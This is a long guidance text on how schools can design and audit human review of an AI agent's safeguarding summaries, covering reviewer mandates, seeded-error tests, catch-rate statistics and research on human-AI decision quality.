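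Managers control many of the conditions that make checking possible. One wanted to see whether AI could reduce social workers' paperwork enough for them to make two home visits a day instead of one. Managers also described pressure to show a return on the investment.

The idea fits social workers only in part. They were in the room, they can change any word of a draft, and one who pastes a draft into a child's file unread has done something wrong. A family harmed by a false note should be able to hold someone to account, and it would be odd if the author of the record had no responsibility for it. The Institute was also warning about what could happen, not reporting a pattern of social workers losing their jobs over AI errors. But if a council doubles a worker's visits, leaves no time for checking and still requires the worker to verify every line, the worker is held responsible for the council's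 decision.

A fair way to divide the responsibility is to ask who could have prevented each failure.

| What happened | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The lead had the records and the time, and approved the summary without opening the file | The lead |
| The lead had no access to the records, or fifty summaries to check in a day | Whoever set up the review that way |
| The lead reported that the agent skipped general notes, and nobody fixed it | The person responsible for the agent |
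| The lead marked a summary "not reviewed", and the meeting relied on it anyway | Whoever chose to use it |

Each row depends on a record made at the time. A lead who says in June that she never had enough hours can prove it much more easily if she marked eleven summaries "not reviewed" in March. That record also makes the label risky for a manager to ignore, which is part of its value.

### When the reviewer is the one who is biased

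Giving people the power to overrule a system also lets their own prejudices affect decisions. A hiring manager may turn down a well-qualified candidate because of an accent. A safeguarding lead may play down a concern about a family she knows and likes, or see neglect more readily in a poor household than in a rich one. The manager in the ICO's case study looked at only some of the amber candidates, and nobody knew on what grounds those candidates got a second chance.

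A better remedy is to ask the reviewer for a reason whether they accept or reject an output. Taking away their power to reject would let every error the system made go through. If only rejections need reasons, nobody can examine the acceptances, where a biased reviewer may do as much harm. With reasons for both on record, a deputy could notice that the lead accepts "no current concerns" more readily for some kinds of family than for others.

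The reason has to be specific to be useful. A later reader learns nothing from "Reviewed, no issues", and reviewers soon choose from a drop-down menu of stock reasons by habit. One line naming the record that counted most is better, such as "Dentist's letter of 4 February shows the toothache was treated". Recording reasons makes bias easier to find but doesn't prevent it, because people can still give a respectable reason for a prejudiced decision.

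A school can also limit overrides in one direction. VioGén lets officers raise a victim's risk level but apparently not lower it, which stops an officer who doesn't believe a woman from reducing her protection. Similarly, the lead could add a concern to a summary on her own but need her deputy's agreement to leave out one that appears in the records. She should still be able to delete anything the agent made up without asking anybody. Unlike the Home Office's form, which makes it harder to disagree with the software, this rule would make it harder to overlook a child. It would also make doubtful concerns harder to remove, which is less kind to families, so the deputy should have to answer within a day or two.

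### A written mandate for each case

A mandate is a short statement of what the reviewer may do. The head signs it, and the staff concerned can read it. The mandate for lesson resources needs only a few lines.

> The class teacher decides whether to use a worksheet made with AI. She may change it or throw it away without giving a reason, and nobody will require her to use AI to save time. Before a sheet goes on the shared drive, a subject specialist checks and signs it. The specialist may refuse a sheet or say there is no time to check it, and the department then uses a published one. Anyone who finds an error tells the named specialist, who corrects or withdraws the sheet that day.

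Under the worksheet mandate, a teacher doesn't have to give reasons for rejecting a worksheet, because rejecting one harms nobody and paperwork would only discourage her. A reviewer who rejects a safeguarding summary does need to give reasons.

A school that uses an AI agent to summarise safeguarding records could adopt rules that let its designated safeguarding lead reject the agent's work. The agent sends each summary only to the lead, and nobody else sees it unless she approves it. She may correct, reject or replace a summary without permission. If she lacks the records or the time, or is too close to the family, she may mark it "not reviewed", and her deputy then reviews it or staff work from the file. The head may go ahead with a meeting without the summary, but may not approve it in her place. For every approval and rejection, the lead notes which records she read and which one mattered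 most, and she needs the deputy's agreement to leave out a recorded concern. The person responsible for the agent answers a reported fault within two working days, and the lead may suspend the agent until then. Her appraisal takes no account of how many summaries she approves or how quickly. None of these rules may delay action to protect a child.

The head may object to the fourth line because they run the school and may know the child well. A head with the right training could serve as the deputy and do the source check, but they won't know what is in the file just because they are the head.

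The mandate is worth testing before anyone depends on it. In the first week, the lead could reject a practice summary half an hour before a meeting, without warning her colleagues. She would learn whether the software holds the page back, whether the person responsible for the agent replies, and whether the head phones to ask her to approve it just this once.

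## Test whether the review catches errors

A school can give its safeguarding lead time, training and a signed mandate, and still not know whether she finds the errors. Inspectors often use a checklist, which might cover whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer is trained. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that a checklist can lead people to assume compliance when the oversight doesn't work. They add that without testable standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. Where a checklist gives no clear answer, they suggest testing whether reviewers detect and correct wrong outputs, though this takes more time and skill.

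An auditor can judge an existing review from four kinds of evidence.

1. **Logs.** How long did each review take, which records did the reviewer open, and what changed between the agent's draft and the approved version?
2. **A blind re-check.** An expert checks a random sample of drafts against the records without knowing what the reviewer decided.
3. **Seeded errors.** A tester puts known mistakes into test copies and counts how many the reviewers find.
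4. **Interviews.** The auditor asks reviewers how they did their most recent checks.

The software must keep the agent's original draft as well as the final text. If it overwrites the draft, nobody can find out later what the reviewer corrected.

### Why an override rate means nothing alone

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change, reject or stop. It is a tempting measure because software can count it at no cost. But suppose 8% of the agent's summaries contain a serious error and reviewers change 1% of them. Even if every change fixed a serious error, they caught at most one error in eight. In general:

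catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If only one summary in 200 contains a serious error, an override rate of 1% may be adequate. A high rate can mislead too, because reviewers who change 20% of summaries may be correcting punctuation while overlooking omissions. The Spanish police's 95% acceptance rate for risk scores is just as hard to interpret.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) also warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, either the model is good or the review is ceremonial. Ghanem goes further, arguing that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That is too strong when the person has reviewed only a few outputs. If one summary in 200 is wrong and the lead has checked 50, there is a 78% chance that none of the 50 contained an error. The override rate becomes useful once someone has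 measured the error rate and the lead has done enough reviews to compare the two.

### Re-check a random sample

The auditor should draw the sample at random from all the drafts, including the ones the lead rejected. The expert must be able to do the lead's job and should not work for her. A safeguarding lead from another school in the same trust would suit, if the data protection officer agrees. Before opening the draft, the expert reads the records and lists the facts it must include. She sees the approved version only after she has judged the draft. The auditor then counts the drafts with a serious error and how many of those errors the lead had corrected.

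The school needs to define a serious error before the test. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had AI models grade how much each fact in a medical consultation mattered. Without written criteria, two models agreed little more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Two models with a written rubric reached 0.66, but they were a different pair grading a different set of facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference.

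The expert can be wrong too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes from public research collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Other researchers treat these notes as correct answers, but every one had at least one material discrepancy. AI models made the comparison using a strict standard, so a human auditor would probably have found fewer discrepancies. Still, the lead should see each alleged error and have a chance to reply before anyone counts it.

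A second AI system is a poor substitute for the expert. Fox's team tested eight ways of asking a model to judge clinical notes and measured how often it scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical correct one. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions (chance is 0.50). It helped to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the better of the two methods that did this still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions.

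A re-check can estimate the error rate but gives little information about the share of errors that reviewers catch, because serious errors are rare. If 8% of drafts are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain about four wrong ones. The auditor needs more errors than that to measure the catch rate, so she has to create some.

If the expert finds a serious omission about a real child, she tells the lead immediately, because the lead's decision about the child can't wait for the audit to end.

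### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airports have the same problem, because real bombs almost never turn up and people tend to miss rare targets. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, reports that this typically happens to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the image was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.

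*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version that applied in January 2020, required the system to give screeners no sign that a fake was coming and to tell them afterwards about both hits and misses. Each screener needed a personal login, and the system had to be able to store individual results for at least 12 months. National authorities had to make sure the images were realistic and up to date.

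Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fake threats were more likely to find the real items, so the fakes are a useful test. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fakes, so a screener who spots 90% of the fakes would probably spot less than 90% of real threats.

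One reason may be that some fakes look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged 34% to have visual faults or to show an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners can learn to recognize signs of fakery instead of the weapon. A seeded error in a summary could cause the same problem if its style doesn't match the sentences around it.

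Buser's team also advise airports to keep covert tests. A screener who sees threats only as projected images may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fake. Similarly, a lead who does well on test copies may still skip the source check in routine work, so a school also needs to re-check real work.

### Seed errors step by step

1. Choose the kinds of error that would do the most harm, such as a missing disclosure, a softened phrase or a remark credited to the wrong relative. Copy some from mistakes the agent has really made.
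2. Take invented files, or closed ones with the names and identifying details changed. Write a correct summary of each and have a second person check it against the file.
3. Put one error into a copy of the summary and record it in an answer key that the reviewers can't see.
4. Check that the error is really there and that the text still reads naturally.
5. Mix the faulty copies with correct ones in random order.
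6. Ask the reviewers to do their normal check with their normal tools, and to write down what they find.
7. Count an error as found only if the reviewer identifies it. Rejecting the summary for some other reason doesn't count. Record the false alarms as well.
8. Show the reviewers the answers, and then replace the errors they have seen.

Step 4 is harder than it looks because a note may state the same fact more than once. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes in which the two versions differed by one error. About a third of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place, so deleting one sentence often didn't remove the fact. When they tried to remove a fact completely, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. If the tester deletes "asked for other children's leftovers" but leaves "raised concerns about food" two paragraphs later, the auditor will not know how to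 score a reviewer who notices nothing.

Errors that a tester plants may also be easier to find than the agent's own. Ghanem suggests dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's errors by her miss rate on planted errors. If she misses 40% of the agent's errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 4, and the test overstates how well she catches the agent's errors. Ghanem also recommends replacing the test material regularly and keeping it confidential.

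Doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages missed, on average, two-thirds of the drafts in which researchers had planted errors, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the research.

### How many errors to seed

Suppose the lead finds 18 of 20 seeded errors. Her measured catch rate is 90%, but with a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so she may miss very few serious errors or almost a third of them.

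A perfect score on a short test doesn't prove much either. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors has a chance of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of finding all 20. To support a claim that her catch rate is above some level *c*, the test needs enough errors that a reviewer at exactly *c* would find them all less than 5% of the time:

cⁿ ≤ 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that she catches more than 90% of errors, a reviewer needs to find all the errors in a test containing at least 29. To show that she catches more than 95%, she needs to find all the errors in a test containing at least 59. If she misses one error, she needs to find 45 out of 46 to support the claim of more than 90%.

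| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 found | Catch rate below about 45% |
| 18 of 20 found | Catch rate between about 70% and 97% |
| 20 of 20 found | Catch rate above 86% |
| 29 of 29 found | Catch rate above 90% |
| 59 of 59 found | Catch rate above 95% |

A short test can show that a review is bad much more easily than it can show that one is good. A school that has never tested its reviewers could start by planting five errors in the AI outputs they check in one afternoon.

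The calculation assumes that each error is a separate trial. Twenty errors, five in each of four files, don't count as twenty trials, because a reviewer may find or miss all five in a file depending on whether they open it. A small school could pool the results of several reviewers, but a strong lead's results could then hide a weak deputy's.

Comparing individual reviewers takes far more data. Buser and colleagues found that airports needed about 100 fake images per screener for a rough comparison, and an average of 214 for one reliable enough to affect someone's job. A school that plants 20 errors a year should use the result to judge the review process, not to appraise staff.

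### Use test copies, never a live file

In an airport, the fake gun exists only on the screen. But a false entry in a live safeguarding file could lead someone to ring a child's home or refer the family to social services, and it might stay on the child's record after everyone has forgotten the test. Removing a fact from a live summary is just as dangerous, because if the reviewer misses the omission, the meeting will go ahead without that fact.

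The tester should keep test copies in a separate folder that the agent can't search, and should delete them after the exercise. A closed file may still identify a child after the names are changed, so only staff who were already entitled to read the original should handle the copy. Invented files avoid that problem but take longer to write.

Reviewers should know that the school runs these tests, why, who will see the results and that some copies are correct. They should not know what the errors are or how many to expect. Airport screeners also know that the system monitors them. A reviewer who discovers a secret test may stop trusting the people who run it.

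The lead will probably be more careful on test copies than on a busy afternoon. Her score therefore measures how well she can review, while the blind re-check measures how well she reviews in her everyday work.

### What the ICO's toolkit asks for

The ICO's *Human review*, a page of its audit toolkit, tells organisations to write a test plan that covers the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable margin of error. It also tells them to log every override with its reasons, report test results to senior management and give reviewers a manageable caseload. The page sets no figures for any of this, so a school has to choose and justify its own.

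The ICO also wants a way to re-review or overturn decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer". A team average can hide such a reviewer. If the lead corrects 6% of summaries and her deputy has corrected none out of 80, the deputy may have had easier files. The auditor can find out by giving both the same test copies. If the deputy misses errors that the lead finds, someone should check the 80 summaries again.

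The ICO's optional measures include "mystery shopping", in which testers give deliberately misleading information to reviewers who disagree with the AI, but the page doesn't explain how to run the exercise. In a school, the lead might reject a test summary and then get a message that the agent has searched again and found nothing. A lead who then accepts the summary without opening the records has the authority to reject it but gives in too easily.

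Ghanem's paper is more detailed, listing seven conditions for effective human review with an indicator for each. The paper is about software security, so the last column gives a school equivalent.

| Condition | Ghanem's indicator | In a school |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded faults without AI help | The lead's score on closed files with no summary |
| Time | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue | Minutes per summary against a timed full check |
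| Information | Fields missing from decision records | Approvals that name no record |
| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions with a judgement on record first; how often it differs from the machine's | Fact lists saved before the summary opens |
| Vigilance | Catch rate over time; override rate against measured error rate | A seeded test each term, with a re-check of live work |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest | Whether the person who bought the agent appraises the lead |
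| Power to halt | Time taken to stop the system in a drill | Minutes needed to hold back a practice summary |

A review could do well on most of these indicators and still catch no errors, because having reporting lines and complete forms doesn't mean reviewers will notice missing entries. Only the competence and vigilance rows measure whether reviewers catch errors. The paper is conceptual and sets no pass marks, and nobody has shown that organisations that do better on the indicators let fewer errors through.

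### Warning signs

Some failures leave traces that an auditor can spot before any testing.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews much shorter than a timed full check | Too many outputs, or the reviewer reads only the summary | Which records the reviewer opened |
| Identical comments on many outputs | The form demands a reason that nobody reads | Three recent approvals, discussed with the reviewer |
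| Changes only to spelling and tone | No access to the records, or no agreed definition of a serious error | A blind re-check |
| Only the people affected report errors | The review comes too late or doesn't look for omissions | One complaint, traced back through the review |
| Approvals bunched just before meetings | Drafts arrive too late | The time each draft reached the reviewer |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A two-minute review may be thorough if the file has three entries, and a reviewer may change only the spelling because nothing else is wrong. A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence, because children rarely see the summaries staff write about them.

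Interviews help to separate the causes if the questions are specific. Reviewers may say yes to "Do you check the source?" out of habit, so the auditor should ask something harder to answer that way, such as "Which record did you open first for yesterday's summary?" The auditor should also ask when the reviewer last rejected something and what happened next. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews, social workers reported errors in their colleagues' notes but none left in their own, so what reviewers say about their own accuracy can't replace a test.

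### An audit of one school's summaries

Suppose a secondary school's AI agent has written 240 safeguarding summaries in 24 weeks. The safeguarding lead edited twelve of them and approved all 240. Before the audit, the governors decide that no more than one summary in 100 should go out with a serious error, meaning an error that would change what a trained lead does next.

A full source check takes 45 minutes on average at this school, but the lead's median review in the logs took 12 minutes. She opened the whole file for 58 of the 240 summaries. Nine of her twelve changes were to style, and three corrected a serious error.

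A lead from another school in the trust re-checks 40 random drafts, which takes 30 hours. Four contain a serious omission, and all four went out uncorrected. She reports each one the same day, and the school follows up with the children concerned.

Four in 40 is an error rate of 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 23%. At that rate, 24 of the 240 drafts would have had a serious error, and the lead corrected three, or one in eight. Even at the low end of the interval, about ten drafts would have had one, and she would have caught fewer than a third.

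The lead reviews 30 test copies with short files and no deadline. Twenty contain one planted error each, and half of those errors reproduce real mistakes by the agent. She finds 18 errors, nine of each kind, and raises one false alarm among the ten correct copies.

She can find such errors when she opens the file. If she caught 70% of them in her daily work, the low end of her test result, the chance of missing all four in the re-check would be less than 1%. The test files were shorter and she knew it was a test, which may explain some of the gap.

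In interviews, the lead says that drafts usually arrive at 3:00 for a 3:30 meeting. She opens the file only if something looks odd. In January she reported that the agent skips general notes, and nobody replied. She has three hours a week for checking, but ten full checks would take seven and a half hours.

The head had been planning to send her on a course, but the evidence points to a shortage of time and a faulty search, which a course would not fix.

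Another four and a half hours a week would help, but not enough. If 10% of drafts contain a serious error and she catches 90% of those errors, one summary in 100 still goes out with a serious error, which is exactly the governors' limit. If she catches 70%, three in 100 do.

The head stops using the agent's summaries in meetings that day, and the lead writes her own from the files. She and her deputy start re-checking the 200 older summaries that were not in the sample, taking those containing "no current concerns" first. At 45 minutes each, this will take 150 hours, so the trust lends them a colleague.

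The head will let the summaries resume, at no more than four a week, on two conditions. The person responsible for the agent must fix the search, and the new version must then produce 59 drafts from closed files without a serious error. That would support a claim that fewer than 5% of its drafts contain a serious error, and the lead would have to catch at least 80% of those errors to stay within the governors' limit. Checking the 59 drafts will take about 44 hours. If one contains a serious error, the sample will have to grow to 93.

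## Decide when human review is the wrong safeguard

Suppose the school in the audit fixes the agent's search, gives the safeguarding lead her extra hours and tests her again a term later. This time she finds only 12 of 20 planted errors. If 5% of the agent's drafts still contain a serious error and she misses 40% of those errors, two summaries in 100 go out with a serious error, twice the rate the governors allow. She already has the time, the records and the authority, so the head has to consider safeguards that depend less on what she notices.

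| Choice | What it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the agent for pupils' files | Every error the agent makes | The lead may miss an entry herself |
| Let the agent find and sort records but not write | Softened wording, wrong speakers | The search may skip a record |
| Let the agent quote records but not summarise them | Softened wording, merged events | It may pick the wrong records to quote |
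| Add an automatic check | Some statements that the records don't support | Most omissions |
| Monitor the agent across many summaries | The same fault recurring for months | The first few children get no protection |
| Tell the people affected and let them correct the record | Errors that only they would recognise | They may never see the record, or it may be unsafe to show them |

Quoting works best if the software copies entries straight from the database, because a language model asked to reproduce an entry may change it. Callum's fourteen entries would fill about a page, so the agent could print them all in date order. A six-year file may run to hundreds of entries. If the agent then picks the important ones, it will again leave entries out, and the omissions may be harder to spot, since Chanda and colleagues found that doctors seldom resisted a wrong answer when a source seemed to support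 it. It is safer for the agent to move likely concerns to the top and keep everything else underneath.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and identified two flaws. According to the research he reviews, the policies ask people to do things they can't do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm's prediction is wrong. The policies also make flawed or controversial systems look acceptable. When something goes wrong, an agency can blame its reviewers, and neither the agency nor the vendor has to answer for the choice of system.

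The audited school had both problems. Its governors could have read that a trained lead had approved every summary and felt reassured, even though she was missing most of the serious errors.

Green proposes that institutions should have to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide empirical evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process. The first stage depends mainly on how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A safeguarding summary needs a great deal of discretion, and an agent that gets one in ten wrong is not very trustworthy.

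Many organisations buy the tool, name a reviewer and test the review later, if ever. Under Green's proposal, a school would instead test the agent and the lead on closed files before the first live summary, and the governors would vote on the results. A single school may struggle to run such a test, so a trust could do it for all its schools, though each would still need to test its own reviewers.

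Green wrote about algorithms that advise officials, before chatbots were common. His evidence shows that people often fail as overseers, but it doesn't show that every review fails. An organisation can accept his demand for proof that review works and still think such proof is possible.

### Oversight built on distrust

Crick discusses Green's critique alongside work by Johann Laux (2024), who also looks beyond the individual reviewer to the institution. Laux borrows an idea from democratic theory. People can trust a democracy partly because its rules assume that officials may be incompetent or corrupt, which is why it has elections, juries and courts. He suggests designing oversight on the same assumption, so that it doesn't rely on either the AI or its overseers being competent and well motivated. He sets out six principles, which a school could apply like this:

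| Principle | In a school |
|---|---|
| Justification | The governors see test results before the agent goes live |
| Periodic mandates | The outside auditor's appointment ends after two years |
| Collective decisions | For the most serious cases, two people list the key facts separately |
| Limited powers | The person who bought the agent doesn't audit it |
| Accountability | Families can take a complaint to someone outside the school |
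| Transparency | The school publishes what it uses the agent for and how the tests went |

The principles can conflict. A new auditor is less likely to go easy on the school but takes time to learn how the agent fails, and groups sometimes amplify their members' errors. Laux offers a design but no trial showing that organisations that follow it let fewer errors through. The design's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on one conscientious person.

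### What an imperfect review still adds

An imperfect reviewer still catches some errors. Green himself notes that child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. The algorithm scored reports of possible abuse or neglect using records public agencies already held. The staff also knew what the caller had said, which gave them a separate reason to doubt a bad score.

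The lead's corrections to three summaries in the audit mattered to three children, but the lead caught only one serious error in eight. The "reviewed" label may also reassure colleagues at the meeting who would otherwise have opened the file. If it does, and they would have found more than one in eight by checking unlabelled summaries themselves, the school would be better off without the review.

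Review also makes someone responsible for the decision. Crick cites work by Crootof and colleagues (2023) on the reasons for putting a person into an automated process, which include justifying a decision, being accountable for it and slowing it down. A mother who asks why the school contacted social services should be able to talk to the person who decided. This is a good reason to have a person make the decision, but that person doesn't have to check an AI summary to make it. The lead can read Callum's file, decide what to do and explain it to his family without the agent writing anything. If she has no real control over the result, naming her as responsible only gives people someone to blame.

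### When the reviewer makes the result worse

Green's worry is that reviewers miss the AI's errors. They can also change correct outputs into wrong ones. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *f* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer fixes, and *b* the share of correct outputs that she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × f > (1 − e) × b

If 10% of a system's outputs are wrong and a reviewer fixes half of them, she reduces the total number of errors only if she introduces errors into fewer than 5.6% of the correct outputs. If only 1% are wrong and she still fixes half, that limit falls to about 0.5%. So a reviewer who improves the results of a poor system can make those of a very good one worse while working in the same way.

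In the audit, the lead found 18 of 20 planted errors and raised one false alarm among ten correct copies. At those rates, in 100 summaries with ten errors, she would fix nine and wrongly query nine. The review would still be worthwhile, because a needless query usually does less harm than a missed disclosure. Ten correct copies are too few to measure the false alarm rate properly, but a test should include correct copies because false alarms can be as common as fixes when errors are rare.

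*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard evidence on this problem. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

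| Person with AI, compared with... | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever did better alone, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Whichever did better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but adding a person to a stronger AI usually made the results worse. In one study, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

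The results varied widely between experiments. The losses came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, which made up about 85% of the results. For tasks where people created something, the average was positive (+0.19) but not significantly different from zero. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. The experiments also predate most current language models, and nearly all left the final decision to the person.

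### Newer comparisons

Trials with language models, mostly in medicine, have had similar results. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a later trial on managing patients' care, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores, but they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

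*From Tool to Teammate* reports the 2026 trial, mentioned earlier, that compared getting the AI's opinion first with getting it second. Clinicians who got it first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those using conventional resources, and clinicians who got it second scored 6.8 points higher. They used a version of GPT customised to work with clinicians, for example by showing them a critique of both the clinician's opinion and the AI's. But even with this design, the trial did not show that clinicians working with the AI did better than the AI alone, as *AI Consilium* points out.

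*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) used 100 real cases in which a generalist had asked a specialist for advice. In the study's updated version, 101 US doctors each wrote management plans for six cases, some with GPT-5.4 and some without. The doctors did better with AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out the AI's good suggestions, and exchanged only 1.8 messages with it on average. The researchers calculated that adding those missed suggestions to the doctors' answers would have scored higher than either the doctors or the AI.

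Medical experts also wrote the standard for scoring those cases, and the choice of standard matters. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors used AI advice selectively, and very few of their edits made the result worse. The doctors focused on the most useful next steps and rationed tests and referrals, whereas a model can list every test in the textbook without consequence. A scoring system that penalises omissions more than unnecessary tests will favour the model, so some of the gap between doctors and AI may reflect what researchers chose to count.

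Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* covered only five cases. The AI alone averaged 33.80 points, physicians with AI 33.62 and physicians alone 28.97, so adding a physician to the AI made no measurable difference to quality.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which the AI beat 78% of them on one measure of accuracy. Giving them its results brought no average improvement, because they gave its advice too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, therefore proposes that the AI should handle the cases where it is confident, and that clinicians should handle the rest and see its advice only when they are unsure. This might suit X-rays, but not safeguarding summaries, which can leave out an important note and still get a high confidence score.

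### What the lead knows that the file does not

The medical comparisons don't fully apply to safeguarding summaries, because in most of them the doctor and the AI had the same written case. Wu and colleagues' cases came from electronic consultations, in which specialists advise using only the patient's record. A safeguarding lead may know things that aren't in the record. She may have seen Callum in the corridor that morning, or know that Dean moved out in May, that Gran rarely complains, or that the lunchtime supervisor doesn't write things down unless she is worried.

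*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of such comparisons, concludes that a person improves on the AI only if they contribute something it lacks. The lead's knowledge of the family could be that contribution, but she adds little if she reads the summary in two minutes without thinking about what else she knows.

An agent can probably find every mention of a surname in 300 records faster and more reliably than the safeguarding lead can. She is probably better, for now, at judging whether hunger in December and toothache in January are connected. Nobody seems to have measured this for safeguarding files, and models are improving quickly. A school or trust could test it on closed files by checking three sets of notes, from the lead, the agent and the two together, against an expert's list of essential facts.

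That test would still leave out anything she knows that nobody wrote down. If she adds it to the summary, a later reader can't tell where it came from, and if it is gossip, nobody can challenge it. She should first make a dated entry in the file saying what she knows and how she knows it, then cite that entry in the summary.

### What automatic checks find and miss

*LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways software can check a summary. One is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one with different meanings, the model may be making something up. This check needs no source, but it can't catch an error that the model makes every time. If the agent's search always skips general notes, all ten summaries of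 Callum's file will agree while leaving out the same entries.

The other way is to compare each statement with the source. Chaturvedi and colleagues give an example in which the source supports three of four claims, so the output scores 0.75. This is below the organisation's threshold of 0.85, so the output goes to a person for review. Chaturvedi and colleagues stress that no threshold suits every use, because a higher one raises more false alarms and a lower one misses more errors. They want a named part of the organisation to choose the threshold and record why.

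The summary of Callum's file makes about five statements. A good check would flag the one that wrongly attributes Dean's remark about breakfast to Gran. It might well pass "There are no current concerns", because the last entry about a formal concern closed it. The summary would then score 80%. After the lead corrected the speaker, it would score 100% without mentioning hunger or toothache, because the check only tests statements the summary makes.

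To find omissions, the software has to work in the other direction, checking whether the summary covers each record. But a short summary leaves out most records on purpose, so another model has to identify which omissions matter. In Fox and colleagues' tests on clinical notes, such checks still missed most omissions. A check like this could find a few that the lead missed, but it isn't a reason to skip the source check.

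Using a second model as the checker can help. Wu and colleagues found that teams of AI agents gave safer medical advice than single general-purpose models. The benefit shrinks if the models fail on the same cases. That may happen because they share training text, as Ghanem warns, or because developers trained both to write short, reassuring prose. A checker that reads only the records the first agent retrieved will also miss everything that agent's search missed, even if a different company made the checker.

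A school that wants a second opinion from a machine should give the checker the whole file, hide the first summary until the checker has made its own list, and use a model from a different company. The school should then test both models on the same planted omissions. If most of the omissions the checker misses are ones the first model also missed, it adds little, however high its average score.

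### Watch the system as well as the page

A faulty search, like a gender bias, can be almost invisible in one summary but obvious across 200. Suppose the person responsible for the agent counts which kinds of record its summaries cited over two terms, and finds that they cited 61% of entries marked as concerns and none of 900 general notes. With an afternoon in the logs, that person could spot a fault that the lead could find only by reading file after file. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight of single outputs.

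Software teams already have tools for this. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations monitor and audit AI systems in use. A system's accuracy can decline while ordinary measures such as processor load stay normal, so the studies describe separate monitoring for changes in the data and the results. Some systems can also automatically block an update that fails a safety test. A school could ask its supplier to stop a new version of the agent from summarising live files until it has passed the test on closed ones.

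The review found that many studies propose designs or prototypes and fewer test them in realistic use. Monitoring also works on a delay. It can stop the agent from ignoring general notes next month, but it can't add entry 7 to the summary staff are reading today. Where data protection law requires a person's meaningful involvement in every decision, monitoring can't replace that.

### Let people correct the record

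Crick argues that notice, reasons, challenge and redress belong in the design of a system just as much as monitoring does. The person affected by a decision may not know that AI played a part in it. Even if they do, a general explanation of how the tool works does little to help them challenge what it did in their case. A useful notice would say which document the AI helped to write, who checked it and whom to contact about a mistake.

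The people described in a record can sometimes find errors that no reviewer could. Callum knows whether anyone took him to the dentist, and an older pupil might notice at once that a summary leaves out the conversation that mattered most to her. Correction works well for facts such as who lives at home, which a parent can confirm over the phone.

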